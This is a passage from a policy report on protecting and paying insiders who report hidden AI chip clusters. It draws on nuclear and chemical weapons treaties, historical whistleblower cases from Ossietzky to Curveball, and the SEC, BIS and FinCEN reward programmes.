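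The most obvious objection was that nobody in a dictatorship would dare to report. Rotblat took Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his example. He argued that if Iraq refused to join the treaty, other states would take this as a sign that it wanted nuclear weapons and would impose sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to include the duty to report in its national law and accept monitoring offices on its territory, which would make reporting easier. A few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. A Science for Peace review of Rotblat's book adds that defectors had provided information even from Iraq.

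This reply is only partly convincing. It shows that a dictatorship would face consequences for staying out of the treaty, but not that one that joined would keep its promise to leave informants alone. A government willing to build a secret bomb would probably be willing to watch who visited the monitoring office. The defectors are better evidence that people will talk, but they had to leave the country first. Rotblat himself accepted that inspectors would need to be much more vigilant in non-democratic countries.

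Critics also worried that a flood of false reports could overwhelm the inspectors or even cause an international crisis. Rotblat noted that a government planning a violation might arrange such a flood to discredit the system. He compared the problem to hoax bomb threats, which societies have learned to live with. He proposed disregarding all anonymous reports, checking each informant's good faith before acting, and possibly punishing people who lied. He thought rewards might sometimes help, but he was wary of them because money could encourage false reports and because he believed people should report out of moral obligation. He would still have covered informants' expenses.

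Rejecting anonymous reports would reduce hoaxes but also exclude the people with the most to fear. Rotblat's two answers are therefore in tension, because he expected brave people to come forward in dictatorships but would have required them to give their names. The MIRI draft instead makes anonymity optional.

Rotblat also took seriously the discomfort of informing on colleagues and neighbours. He compared it to the taboos against telling tales in families, schools and trade unions, and observed that such taboos often benefit people who mistreat weaker members of the group. He argued that people should develop a "loyalty to mankind" on top of their loyalty to their country, and that the stigma would fade once national and international law approved of reporting. He offered little evidence that this would happen, and he conceded that it would take a considerable educational effort.

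Some of his argument was specific to nuclear weapons. He expected a secret programme to need many specialists and complex facilities, and he expected citizens to do a great deal to prevent a nuclear war. A hidden cluster of AI chips might need very few people, and the public has not experienced an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

Later writers kept Rotblat's term but often applied it to methods other than reporting by insiders. Bansak (2012) discusses phone-based sensors and automated analysis of social media alongside formal whistleblowing systems, and doubts the prospects of the whole field. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* focuses on big data, social media and commercial satellite images. The Princeton workshop report describes a community of researchers, mostly in Western countries, who study such public sources and publish what they find. They don't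 have to defy their own governments to do so, which may help explain why this approach has spread while protection for insiders has not.

### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, has the most complete text on reporting violations. Groups of lawyers, scientists and doctors wrote it in 1997 and revised it in 2007. Costa Rica submitted the first version to the UN, and later submitted the revised version with Malaysia. The United Nations (2008) circulated the revised version as a General Assembly document.

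Under Article VII, anyone who knows of a violation must report it to a new international agency. This duty takes precedence over national security laws and employment contracts. The article then gives the person who reports several kinds of protection:

- Nobody can arrest, prosecute or try them for giving information to the agency or to a national authority.
- Employers cannot discriminate against them, or against anyone who opposes a suspected violation or testifies about one.
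- If a national court or authority rules against them because of their report, they can appeal to the agency, whose decision is final.
- If they are in danger where they live, they have a right of asylum in every other member state.

The appeal is probably the most radical part, because a state would have to let an international agency overrule its own courts in a case that might involve its most sensitive military secrets. The draft leaves blank the number of months allowed for filing an appeal and does not explain how the agency could free someone the state refused to release.

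The article also has a leniency rule. A person who confesses to a violation before the agency hears about it from anyone else may escape punishment, depending on how serious the violation was and whether its consequences can be reversed. This could be useful because the people who know most about a violation may have taken part in it, as in some of the known chip diversion cases. The rule would also give each participant a reason to confess before the others did.

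The draft has some passages in square brackets, which negotiators use for unsettled wording. One would let the agency's Executive Council pay people for important information. Another would make immunity from prosecution depend on good faith. Without that condition, someone who invented an accusation to harm a rival would have the same protection as an honest witness. A third would keep reports confidential until formal charges, except where investigators needed to disclose them. Even if states accepted that wording, the informant could lose confidentiality just when the accused learned of the charges.

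The agency's procedures create another risk. Its staff would consult the state concerned about doubts raised by confidential sources, and would tell the Executive Council about any they could not resolve. An accused government might therefore hear about a suspicion before the Council did. If only a handful of people could have known the facts, the government could guess who had reported them. The public register in the draft creates a similar problem. *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2015) explains that the agency would publish most of the information it gathered, but withhold whatever could endanger commercial secrets or national security. That summary does not list an informant's safety as a reason to withhold information.

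States never negotiated on the Model Convention, because those with nuclear weapons were unwilling to discuss a treaty to abolish them. Governments that rejected the entire treaty did not need to give an opinion on Article VII, its protection for whistleblowers, so the treaty's failure is very weak evidence of what they thought of that article.

### The 2017 ban treaty

The 2017 negotiations on a nuclear ban treaty were a better test. The UN working group that helped prepare them had listed citizen reporting among possible verification measures. During the talks, *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) called for a "Rotblat clause" requiring states to pass laws that would oblige citizens to report prohibited activities and protect those who did. The paper argued that informants would be especially valuable for exposing weapons research, which leaves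 fewer physical traces than a stockpile.

The negotiators did not agree to it, according to the Princeton workshop report, which gives no reason. The finished *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) requires each member to take measures, including criminal penalties, against people who carry out banned activities on its territory, but it does not require members to protect anyone who reports those people.

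This result is discouraging because a Rotblat clause would have been easier for these states to accept than for the United States or China. Mian and colleagues count 130 states in the negotiations, of which 123 already had comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA. None of the nuclear-armed states took part, so the participants had no nuclear weapons to hide. But they were also writing a short treaty in a few months and left much of the detail on verification for later, so they may have dropped the clause to save time rather than because they opposed it.

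### The nearest rules in force

Outside arms control, the closest thing to a worldwide rule on protecting people who report wrongdoing is in the UN Convention against Corruption of 2003. Nearly every state has joined it, including the United States and China. Article 32 covers witnesses and experts who testify about corruption. States must take appropriate measures, within their means, to protect them and, where appropriate, their relatives from retaliation. These measures can include moving people to a safe place and limiting disclosure of their identity.

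Article 33 covers people who report corruption in good faith and on reasonable grounds, whether or not they ever testify, but its protection is much weaker. States need only "consider" protecting these people from unjustified treatment, so a government that considered it and did nothing would have complied. This difference matters because most whistleblowers report long before a trial, and many cases never reach one.

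The convention would also cover only part of what an insider might know about chips. Suppose a smuggler bribes a customs officer to let a shipment of servers through. Article 33 covers a clerk who reports the bribe to the authorities, but not one who reports only the servers. The article also applies to reports made to "competent authorities", which in practice usually means the clerk's own government, so it is little help if that government is hiding the chips.

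A human rights treaty comes closer to what chip inspectors would need. The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture allows a UN subcommittee to visit prisons and talk to people in private. Article 15 forbids officials from punishing anyone for giving the subcommittee information, "whether true or false". The states that joined have accepted both rules, at least on paper. However, neither the United States nor China has joined, and prison conditions are usually less sensitive than military computing.

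### When inspectors disagree with their own organisation

International inspectorates give their own employees some protection. The IAEA's whistleblower policy covers staff who report misconduct within the agency, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has an internal oversight office that looks into such complaints. These rules do not protect a technician at an inspected site. They are also designed mainly for problems such as fraud and harassment, and are less suited to cases where an inspector believes managers have misrepresented the evidence.

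The OPCW faced this accusation after an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, in which dozens of people died. In March 2019 its fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to assign blame. In May an internal engineering assessment by the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson leaked. Henderson considered it more likely that people had placed two gas cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. Placement by hand would have pointed away from the Syrian government. A second inspector had complained that managers changed an early draft report in ways that misrepresented the evidence, and WikiLeaks published internal documents about the dispute.

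The two inspectors said they had first raised their concerns internally and never received a proper scientific hearing. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, supported their request for a hearing. The OPCW's leadership replied that the pair had played limited roles and had not seen much of the later analysis. Investigators appointed by the OPCW concluded in February 2020 that both had breached their confidentiality obligations. Fernando Arias, the Director-General at the time, said they were not whistleblowers but individuals who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

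In January 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team had identified. This is strong evidence against Henderson's conclusion about the cylinders, but it does not settle whether the OPCW treated the dissenting inspectors fairly.

The dispute was especially damaging because each side could appeal to a legitimate principle. States will not admit inspectors who leak secrets, so OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. But states also need to know if managers have suppressed a finding, and an inspector who cannot persuade those managers has no clearly protected way to tell the member states. Syria, the accused government, and its ally Russia used the leaks to attack the OPCW's findings. The same conflict could arise under the MIRI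 draft, because the Coalition Technical Body would both receive whistleblowers' reports and help run the inspections that check them.

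## What happened to people who exposed secret weapons programmes?

No treaty protected the people in the six cases below, and most of them spoke up anyway. In five cases the information was largely accurate. In the sixth, a defector invented his story and governments acted on it. The secrets were about aircraft, nuclear plants, nerve agents and germ weapons, but anyone reporting a hidden cluster of AI chips would face the same problems of whom to tell and how to be believed.

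### Germany's hidden air force, 1929

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having military or naval aircraft. In March 1929 the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer and journalist, about two flying units that worked for the armed forces under civilian names. One was supposedly a coastal department of the airline Lufthansa. The other was at the Johannisthal-Adlershof airfield in Berlin, where Kreiser had worked. He wrote that each had 30 to 40 aircraft, some of which were not always in Germany.

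At the trial of Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, the prosecution confirmed the article when a military expert testified under oath that both units were disguised military establishments. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court, refused to hear any of the 19 defence witnesses. In November 1931 it sentenced both men to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets.

BGH (1992), a decision of Germany's present Federal Court of Justice, records the 1931 court's reasoning. The judges held that citizens owed their country loyalty, had no right to denounce its breaches of international law in public, and could press for compliance only through the domestic authorities. Kreiser's article suggested that this route did not work well. According to Kreiser, after a member of parliament asked about the Berlin unit, then called "Department M", the defence minister had it moved and renamed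 so that a second question would not draw attention to what the M stood for. Citizens could not report to the Allied arms inspectors either, because they had left Germany in 1927.

The secret activity was illegal in Germany too, but that made no difference. Decrees from 1926 set a penalty of a fine or up to three months in prison for building military aircraft or giving banned military flight training. The sentence for exposing the secret air force was therefore six times as long as the maximum for helping to build it.

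The Allies probably learned little from the article. When Ossietzky's daughter later sought a retrial, one of her expert historians concluded that in March 1929 the Allies already knew of serious violations but not of a systematic plan to rearm in the air. He thought the article had added some details. This didn't help her case, because even a few new details meant that secret information had reached foreign governments. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the retrial in 1992. It could consider new facts but not whether the 1931 judges had misapplied the law, so its refusal was not an endorsement of their reasoning.

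Kreiser fled to France within days of the verdict and published more about German rearmament there. The Nazi government stripped him of his citizenship in 1934, and he died in Brazil. Ossietzky served 227 days before a Christmas amnesty freed him, but the Nazis arrested him again two months later. The Nobel Prize organisation's biography, *Carl von Ossietzky*, describes how he developed tuberculosis and a serious heart condition after torture and abuse in a concentration camp. He received the Nobel Peace Prize as a prisoner and was still under police supervision when he died in 1938, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Carl von Ossietzky as prisoner in a concentration camp c. 1934*. The Nazis persecuted many of their critics, so the article can't explain everything that happened to the two men.

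West Germany changed the law in 1968. Under its criminal code, a fact that breaches an arms control agreement, and that the government is hiding from its treaty partners, is not a state secret. But the code still punishes anyone who endangers the country's security by passing such a fact to a foreign power or its intermediary. Kreiser might now be safe publishing his article, but could still go to prison for giving the same information to the French embassy. It is unclear whether an international inspectorate counts as a foreign power, and an insider would want to know before contacting one.

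### Dimona, 1986

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from 1977 to 1985. Security officers questioned him several times about his left-wing politics, but he kept his job. He then smuggled in a camera and took about sixty photographs of the plant where Israel extracted plutonium for weapons.

Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the programme broke no treaty and the IAEA had no right to inspect the plant. Vanunu left the country in January 1986 and settled in Australia. There he met Oscar Guerrero, a freelance journalist, who persuaded him that the story could be worth up to a million dollars. Guerrero took it to the *Sunday Times* in London.

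The newspaper had reason to be careful because it had recently published the forged Hitler diaries. The reporter Peter Hounam questioned Vanunu for nearly two weeks in Sydney, then brought him to London for almost three more weeks. Frank Barnaby, who had worked on British nuclear weapons, interviewed him to look for scientific flaws and found his account "totally convincing". According to the newspaper's report, *Revealed*, the flow rates Vanunu gave for the plant matched the quantities of plutonium he said it produced. Theodore Taylor, a former American weapons designer, also reviewed the evidence. Another reporter went to Israel, where neighbours and university staff confirmed who Vanunu was.

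Vanunu described a plant that produced about 30 kilograms of plutonium a year, and said each weapon used about 4 kilograms. That would be enough for seven or eight weapons a year, and the newspaper estimated that Israel had made more than 100 in total. He knew much less about the finished weapons because he had worked on the materials, not the components. His evidence suggested that Israel might be making boosted fission bombs, which use a little fusion fuel to increase their yield, but he had no specific evidence of full hydrogen bombs.

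Israel already knew about Vanunu while the *Sunday Times* was checking his story. According to the American journalist Louis Toscano, Guerrero had gone to an Israeli consulate in August and offered to help find a "traitor", hoping to be paid for that as well. On 7 September two men who said they were from Israel's internal security service visited Vanunu's brother. According to Hounam's account, Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, Vanunu grew irritated with his minders and was upset that the paper had postponed publication for more checks. He began going for walks alone, and an Israeli agent posing as an American tourist befriended him. On 30 September she persuaded him to fly with her to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel by ship. The *Sunday Times* published the story on 5 October.

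An Israeli court convicted Mordechai Vanunu of treason and espionage in a closed trial and sentenced him to 18 years. He served the full term, including more than 11 years in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, Israel has banned him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission, and he has gone back to prison for breaking these rules. Norway and Sweden rejected his requests for asylum because he had applied from abroad. He was still unable to leave Israel in 2026.

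In the Federation of American Scientists' *Israel Should Allow Vanunu to Emigrate*, Charles Ferguson and Frank von Hippel acknowledge that Vanunu broke Israeli law but argue that Israel should let him leave the country. His disclosures gave outside researchers unusually detailed information about Israeli plutonium production, but they didn't lead to inspections. Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

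### Soviet and Russian nerve agents, 1991–1994

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, spent more than two decades at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons research. In his later years there, he worked to stop foreign intelligence services from learning about its research, partly by checking whether traces of secret substances were escaping from its buildings. The job gave him a good deal of knowledge about what the institute was trying to hide.

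The institute had developed a new family of nerve agents, now called Novichok. Mirzayanov believed that the military planned to keep them while the government negotiated a global ban on chemical weapons. His first article about the institute's work, in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, attracted little attention. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a more detailed article in the weekly *Moscow News*. He also spoke to an American reporter.

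Like Vanunu, Mirzayanov exposed a programme that no treaty in force prohibited. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature only in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed an agreement in 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons, but it never entered into force. No international inspectorate for chemical weapons existed, and he would have had to complain to the state that was running the programme.

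Russian security officers arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992 for revealing state secrets. As in Ossietzky's case, the prosecution helped confirm his claims, because its experts could hardly call the new agents a state secret without acknowledging that they existed. His defenders replied that he had published no formulas or technical details that would help anyone make them. His closed trial opened in January 1994. He refused to cooperate and the authorities jailed him again, but prosecutors dropped the case in March after protests from scientists and human rights groups abroad. He had already lost his job, and he later moved to the United States.

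Dropping the charges spared Mirzayanov a long sentence, but it didn't lead anyone to investigate the programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so it covered Novichok agents in principle. But they weren't on its lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to routine inspection. Member states added them only in 2019, the year after a Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury and 27 years after Mirzayanov and Fyodorov's article appeared.

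### A defector from Saddam Hussein's family, 1995

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, knew more about Iraq's weapons than almost anyone because he had been in charge of them as the minister responsible for military industry. On 8 August 1995 he fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, who were both Saddam's daughters. His motives had more to do with a family power struggle than with disarmament.

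After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. A special commission, UNSCOM, carried out the inspections with the IAEA. UNSCOM found that Iraq could not account for large imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons.

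Kamel's escape led Iraq to disclose more about its weapons programmes before inspectors had spoken to him. The government apparently assumed that he would tell them everything, and decided to speak first. It invited UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, to Baghdad, blamed Kamel for hiding the programmes, and admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also disclosed a crash programme, begun in 1990, to build a nuclear weapon from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. On 20 August officials took Ekéus to a chicken farm that had belonged to Kamel, where he found crates holding more than half a million pages of documents.

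Ekéus and his colleagues interviewed Kamel in Amman two days later. They could compare his statements with the new documents and with four years of their own inspections. Kamel also gave them useful information about other sources. He called Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had left the country in 1994, a professional liar. Hamza later told Western audiences, wrongly, that Iraq's nuclear programme was still active.

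Most importantly, Kamel said that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons and that only documents and designs remained. The interview stayed confidential until 2003. In the meantime, American officials cited his defection as proof that Iraq hid weapons from inspectors, but left out his claim that the weapons no longer existed. They had some reason to doubt him, since he had spent years deceiving the inspectors. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no evidence of a remaining arsenal and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

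Kamel hoped to replace Saddam, but neither foreign governments nor the Iraqi opposition wanted him. In February 1996 he accepted a promise of a pardon and returned to Iraq. Men from his own clan killed him and his brother three days later.

### Natanz, 2002

An exiled opposition group, rather than an identifiable insider, disclosed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The United States listed the group's main member as a terrorist organisation at the time, so the group's word alone carried little weight.

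The group correctly identified the location of Natanz but described it only as a plant for making nuclear fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research organisation in Washington, bought commercial satellite images of the site and concluded in December 2002 that it was probably for enriching uranium with gas centrifuges. The IAEA had asked to visit in September and was admitted in February 2003. Its inspectors found a pilot plant under construction and an underground hall designed for about 50,000 centrifuges.

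The secret construction was not clearly illegal, because the safeguards rules then applying to Iran required it to give the IAEA a new plant's design only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But the visit led to more inspections, which uncovered violations, including undeclared uranium imports and centrifuge tests at a workshop in Tehran. Iran renovated the workshop before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. Inspectors could not detect AI chips this way, because the chips leave no lasting trace in a room once removed.

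The source of the opposition group's information is still disputed. The group credits its own network inside Iran. In 2006 an adviser to Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, told *The New Yorker* that a friendly government had offered the information to more than one opposition group. Some journalists have named Israel as that government. American intelligence also appears to have been watching the site before the press conference. These accounts can all be partly true, because a foreign service could have added to what the group's contacts already knew.

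A government might use a messenger because publishing its own intelligence could expose a source, and because other countries might dismiss the accusation as propaganda. A report that seems to come from an employee may therefore come from a rival government. Inspectors could still use such a report, as the IAEA used the one about Natanz, if they could check the claim without relying on whoever made it. If an Iranian insider did supply the site's location, going through an exile group may also have protected that person, whom nobody has publicly identified.

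### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, arrived in Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he had helped build truck-mounted laboratories that could make biological weapons and be moved to avoid inspectors. Intelligence officers codenamed him "Curveball". Between early 2000 and September 2001, the BND passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on them.

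In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council as part of the case for war. Al-Janabi had made them up. He admitted this to *The Guardian* in 2011 and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam's government. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb had already concluded in 2005 that American agencies had relied almost entirely on him for their judgement about Iraqi biological weapons. The United States had other reasons for invading and might have gone to war without him, but his story made the public case seem much stronger.

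Several checks failed, some of them quite basic:

- **Access to the source.** The BND would not let American officers question him. One American met him briefly in 2000, for a medical examination, and later raised doubts about his reliability. The CIA did not interview him properly until March 2004, a year after the invasion.
- **Responsibility for vetting.** The Defense Intelligence Agency passed on his reports without trying to establish whether he was honest. It treated that as somebody else's job.
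- **Corroboration.** Analysts thought that other sources supported him. The agency had already identified one of these as a fabricator, but did not withdraw or correct his reporting, and the claim stayed in Powell's speech.
- **Warnings.** The BND said that it could not verify his claims, and a senior CIA officer, Tyler Drumheller, said that he had warned his superiors that the source might be a fabricator. The CIA's director, George Tenet, denied receiving that warning.
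- **Physical evidence.** Al-Janabi claimed that trucks drove in and out of a particular building. Satellite images showed a wall in the way, and some analysts explained it as Iraqi deception. UN inspectors visited the site a few days after Powell's speech and found that the wall was real.

Within about five weeks, the *Sunday Times* had asked a nuclear weapons expert to look for flaws in Vanunu's story and sent someone to check his background. The intelligence agencies had years and far more money, but the people who relied on al-Janabi's claims could not question him, partly because each agency kept its sources secret from the others.

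Officials' expectations also affected whom they believed. American officials largely ignored Kamel, who had told inspectors that Iraq's weapons were gone, but believed al-Janabi, who said that Iraq was still making them. Neither man was an obviously trustworthy witness, but al-Janabi's claim matched what governments already thought.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who received the information | International rule in force | Lawful and safe channel | What became of the source |
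| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kreiser and Ossietzky, 1929 | The public, through a magazine | Treaty of Versailles | Domestic authorities only; Allied inspectors had left | 18-month sentences; Kreiser fled abroad |
| Vanunu, 1986 | A foreign newspaper | None that bound Israel | None | Abduction, 18 years in prison and continuing restrictions |
| Mirzayanov, 1991–92 | Russian and foreign press | None that banned the programme | None | Lost his job; two periods in jail; prosecutors dropped the charges |
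| Kamel, 1995 | UN inspectors and foreign governments | Security Council disarmament orders | Inspectors could receive reports but not protect him in Iraq | Killed after returning |
| Natanz, 2002 | The public, through an exile group | IAEA safeguards | IAEA could receive reports but not protect an Iranian source | Unknown |
| Curveball, 1999–2001 | German intelligence | Security Council disarmament orders, but his claims were false | Inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 | Asylum in Germany |

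Kreiser, Vanunu and Mirzayanov all went to the press, but they had no inspectorate to go to, so their choice doesn't show that insiders prefer journalists. Kamel spoke to inspectors, but only after he left Iraq. In every case where the report was accurate and the source is known, the source suffered serious harm. None of these sources had a channel that could both act on their report and protect them.

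Governments used secrecy law to prosecute the three people who went to the press, although prosecutors dropped the case against Mirzayanov. Only the German case involved a treaty that bound the accused government, and the court explicitly held that the government's breach of it was no defence. The judgment shows that a state can sign an arms agreement and imprison someone for revealing that it broke the agreement, and that its own courts can find this lawful. A single judgment from 1931 can't establish how courts would treat such a case today.

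The 1995 disclosures about Iraq and those about Natanz led to inspections and further discoveries, while those that reached only the press did not. This fits the idea that a report is more useful when inspectors can follow it up. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions, and Iran was under growing American pressure, so the inspectors had unusual leverage in both cases.

Six well-known cases are also a badly biased sample. It omits insiders who stayed silent and those whom security services caught before they could tell anyone. In Weimar Germany, some much less familiar people fared worse than Ossietzky. Courts gave pacifists who revealed illegal arms caches 10 to 15 years for treason, and paramilitaries murdered people they suspected of informing. The sample is biased in the other direction too, because it omits insiders who secretly told a foreign government or an inspectorate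 and were never found out.

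## Which laws already protect or pay people who report export control violations?

No US programme pays for reports of export violations as such, and no federal law specifically protects the job of an employee who makes one. Insiders have to make their reports fit programmes that Congress and the Justice Department designed for other offences. Protection ought to be easier to arrange for them than for Kreiser, Vanunu and Mirzayanov, who exposed secrets that their own governments wanted to keep, because somebody who tells BIS about smuggled AI chips is helping a government enforce its law.

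### The securities programme that others copy

The best-known of these programmes belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The programme pays people who voluntarily provide "original information", meaning their own knowledge or analysis rather than information copied from public sources. The information must lead to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The whistleblower receives 10 to 30% of the money the government collects, or a share of that award if there are several whistleblowers in the case.

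A whistleblower gets no award from a fine that the government doesn't collect. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes an insider who explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses, but received no payment because the government had not collected any money. The same could easily happen in chip smuggling cases, since a small overseas reseller can dissolve before paying.

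Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if they file through a lawyer, but the SEC must learn who they are before it pays them. If an employer retaliates, they can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited this protection to people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who is fired after telling only a manager has to rely on other, generally weaker laws.

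The SEC's whistleblower programme awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The previous year's total was $255 million, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). Totals vary a lot because a few large cases can account for most of a year's awards. The programme had paid $1.3 billion by early 2023, in cases that led to more than $6 billion in sanctions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Expansive New Bank Secrecy Act, Sanctions Whistleblower Program*.

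Most tips to the SEC earn no award. The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. It denied awards to 275 people who applied. It reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. China was among the five foreign countries from which the SEC received the most tips. This suggests that some people in China will report to an American agency, although reporting a fraud on investors is much less dangerous than reporting a military supplier.

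A chip insider can use the SEC's whistleblower programme only if the export violation also breaks securities law. For example, if a listed server maker told investors that it followed the export rules while its managers knew about illegal sales, an employee could report the false statement to the SEC. An employee of a private reseller in Kuala Lumpur would usually have no such statement to report.

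### Telling BIS directly

BIS accepts tips, including anonymous ones, by telephone and through an online form. Anyone, including a driver or a competitor, can use these channels to report directly to the agency that can investigate. BIS has no programme for paying people who report violations, but the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create one. According to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), the Senate had passed the bill by June 2026 but the House had not.

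Export law has encouraged companies to report violations more than it has encouraged individuals to do so. A compliance note that BIS (2023) issued with the Justice and Treasury departments covers the Justice Department's policy on voluntary self-disclosure, which offers companies leniency for reporting their own violations. The employer receives this leniency, although an employee who discovers a violation can make the disclosure possible.

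Federal criminal law gives people who tip off BIS some protection. Section 1513(e) of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to deliberately harm a person's livelihood for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime. However, a prosecutor has to bring the case, and a conviction would not give the worker their job back.

Employment law in some states may be more useful. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to a government agency or to a manager with authority to investigate. That should include export controls. Nvidia and Supermicro both have their headquarters in California, so many people at the centre of the chip trade may already have a right to sue over retaliation, whether or not they work on AI. A truck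 driver in Texas has much less protection, because Texas courts protect private-sector employees fired for refusing to commit a crime, but generally not those fired for reporting someone else's.

### When FinCEN's programme reaches an export case

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, runs the whistleblower programme closest to what a chip insider would need. Congress created it in its present form in January 2021 to cover violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks and some other businesses to keep records and report suspicious transactions. In December 2022 Congress extended the programme to violations of economic sanctions and set a minimum award of 10%. The maximum is 30%, the same as the SEC's.

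An award requires a "covered action", as defined in FinCEN's proposed rule, *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026). The Treasury or the Justice Department must bring the action, and the sanctions must exceed $1 million. The action must include a violation of the Bank Secrecy Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the Trading With the Enemy Act or a law against drug kingpins, or a conspiracy to violate one of them.

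Illegal chip exports usually fall outside this definition because the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 to govern BIS's export rules, isn't on the list. For many years before that, BIS enforced its rules under IEEPA, which is on the list. A penalty that BIS imposes alone also cannot be a covered action, because BIS is part of the Commerce Department.

An export penalty can still count as a "related action" if the same information also led to a covered action. BIS drew attention to this possibility in an April 2023 memorandum, summarised by Greenberg Traurig. The day after issuing it, BIS announced a $300 million penalty against Seagate for selling hard drives to Huawei without a licence. Because the penalty came from BIS alone, an insider who had prompted the case would have received no award under FinCEN's rules.

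If the same tip had also led the Treasury to collect $2 million for a sanctions violation, the award would be 10 to 30% of the combined $302 million, or between $30.2 million and $90.6 million. If the Treasury penalty were $900,000 and there were no other qualifying action, the award would again be zero. The award would depend almost entirely on a minor part of the case, which the whistleblower might not know existed when reporting.

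The link to sanctions will often be missing. Sanctions may well apply if the chips go to Russia or Iran, but a Chinese company can be on BIS's list of restricted buyers without being under Treasury sanctions that forbid trade with it. Adding one of the main criminal money laundering charges to a smuggling indictment wouldn't be enough either, because those offences are in title 18 of the US Code, which is not on FinCEN's list.

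If a Justice Department case includes one listed offence, FinCEN would count all the fines in that case, including those for unlisted offences. It could also combine several small Treasury and Justice Department actions based on substantially the same facts. But it would exclude forfeited property, which could be a large part of what is recovered from smugglers.

FinCEN shares tips with several Justice Department offices, including the one responsible for counterintelligence and export control, according to its *Whistleblower Program* page. So a tip could help an export case even if it never earned an award.

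#### Who could claim

Under the proposal, a whistleblower can pass on something a colleague said without having seen the violation. A shipping clerk who heard from a driver where the servers went could qualify, as could somebody who analysed public trade data and found something important that others had missed. Whistleblowers can live anywhere and have any nationality. They can report anonymously without a lawyer, but they need one to apply anonymously for an award.

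People who took part in the violation can also claim an award, unless a court convicts them over it. When calculating the award, the bureau would exclude anything they had to pay themselves and any penalties based largely on conduct they had directed. The award could therefore attract a salesman who had falsified paperwork on his boss's orders, while the boss could make little or nothing from the company's fine.

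The proposal excludes certain foreign officials because FinCEN fears that paying them would look like interference in other countries and could damage cooperation. A customs officer in a transit country who noticed that a shipment's papers were false would probably be ineligible for an award, even though smugglers can offer that officer a bribe.

To qualify for an award, directors, compliance staff and auditors would generally have to wait 120 days after learning of a violation before reporting it to FinCEN. The delay gives a company time to investigate and report itself, but it also gives a smuggler four months to move the hardware. A seller's compliance staff, who would be subject to the wait, are often the people who check where chips are going.

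The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, and the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto object to several parts of the proposal in National Law Review's *Help Save the AML Whistleblower Program* (2026). They point out that the proposal offers almost no guidance for people reporting from abroad, where US bans on retaliation do not apply. This is a serious problem for chips because much of the smuggling happens in Asia. They also complain that the proposal disqualifies compliance officers, but its text only requires them to wait. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has a financial interest in broad eligibility.

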